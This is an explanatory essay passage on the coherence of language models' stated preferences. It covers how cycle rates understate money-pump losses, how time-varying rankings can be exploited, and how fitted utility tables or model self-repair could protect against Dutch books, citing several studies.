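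The cycle rate also doesn't reflect how much money a model could lose to a cycle. Suppose a model ranks 500 outcomes perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. This one mistake creates 498 cycles, one for each outcome in between, so the cycle rate is about 0.0024%. But a trader could swap the model's best outcome for the worst, then charge it a great deal to trade back up through an outcome in between. A model with a much higher rate might have cycles only among outcomes it values almost equally, and would pay very little for each swap. This second case is probably more common, since noisy answers are most likely to conflict when the options are close in value.

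Inconsistency over time may not appear as a cycle. Suppose a model has two opposite rankings and answers from each half the time. On average it is indifferent between any two options, so its averaged preferences contain no strict cycle. But a trader can still exploit the model if it will pay a penny to swap for whichever option its current ranking favours. He repeats an offer until the model accepts, then does the same with the reverse swap, and earns a penny for about every two offers.

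One limit on this kind of trade is practical, since no trader can supply most of the outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list, such as a legal right for AIs to own property. In all these experiments, the models stated preferences or made hypothetical choices, and they lost nothing when they contradicted themselves.

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper connected such contradictions directly to exploitation in a 2025 conference paper, *Dutch books and money pumps*. According to Andrews, they observed that intransitive preferences in language models can be turned into money pumps, and incoherent probabilities into Dutch books. They proposed reducing these weaknesses by processing the model's outputs, without retraining the model.

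One simple way to protect a language model from exploitation would be to fit a ranking to its answers and use the ranking to decide every trade. For 500 outcomes, this takes a table of 500 utilities, and no series of swaps among those outcomes could leave the model with one of lower utility than it started with. The protection would depend on recognising each outcome when it is described in different words. If the table listed two descriptions of the same outcome with different utilities, a trader could charge the model for swapping the lower-rated one for the higher.

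A model might also repair its own preferences. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model states its preference for every pair among six game cards. A program finds all the cycles and, for each one, asks the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove it. Six cards form only 20 groups of three, so the program can check them all.

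*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that no repair could be complete, because any system that works by predicting the next word must have incoherent credences and intransitive preferences. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish how large the incoherence must be. A system that would pay only a millionth of a penny for each cycle of trades is exploitable in principle, but the electricity needed to make the trades would cost more than they earned.

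How hard it is for a model to be coherent also depends on the options it has to choose between. Researchers could list all the outcomes, jokes, cities and ladders in these experiments, and the assets could vary without limit but had only two attributes each. None of the experiments covered a large class of compactly described options, such as the billion or so bundles that thirty of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes would form if they could all happen together. Adding up the utilities of the separate outcomes would be a quick way to compare such bundles, but it would be wrong wherever one outcome changes the value of another, as when a parrot is worth less to someone who also receives a cat.

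Random sampling would be a poor check on such preferences. If a model ranked the billion bundles perfectly except that it preferred the worst to the best, testing random groups of three at a billion groups a second would take about six years on average to find a cycle. A trader who thought to ask about the best and the worst would find the mistake with one question.
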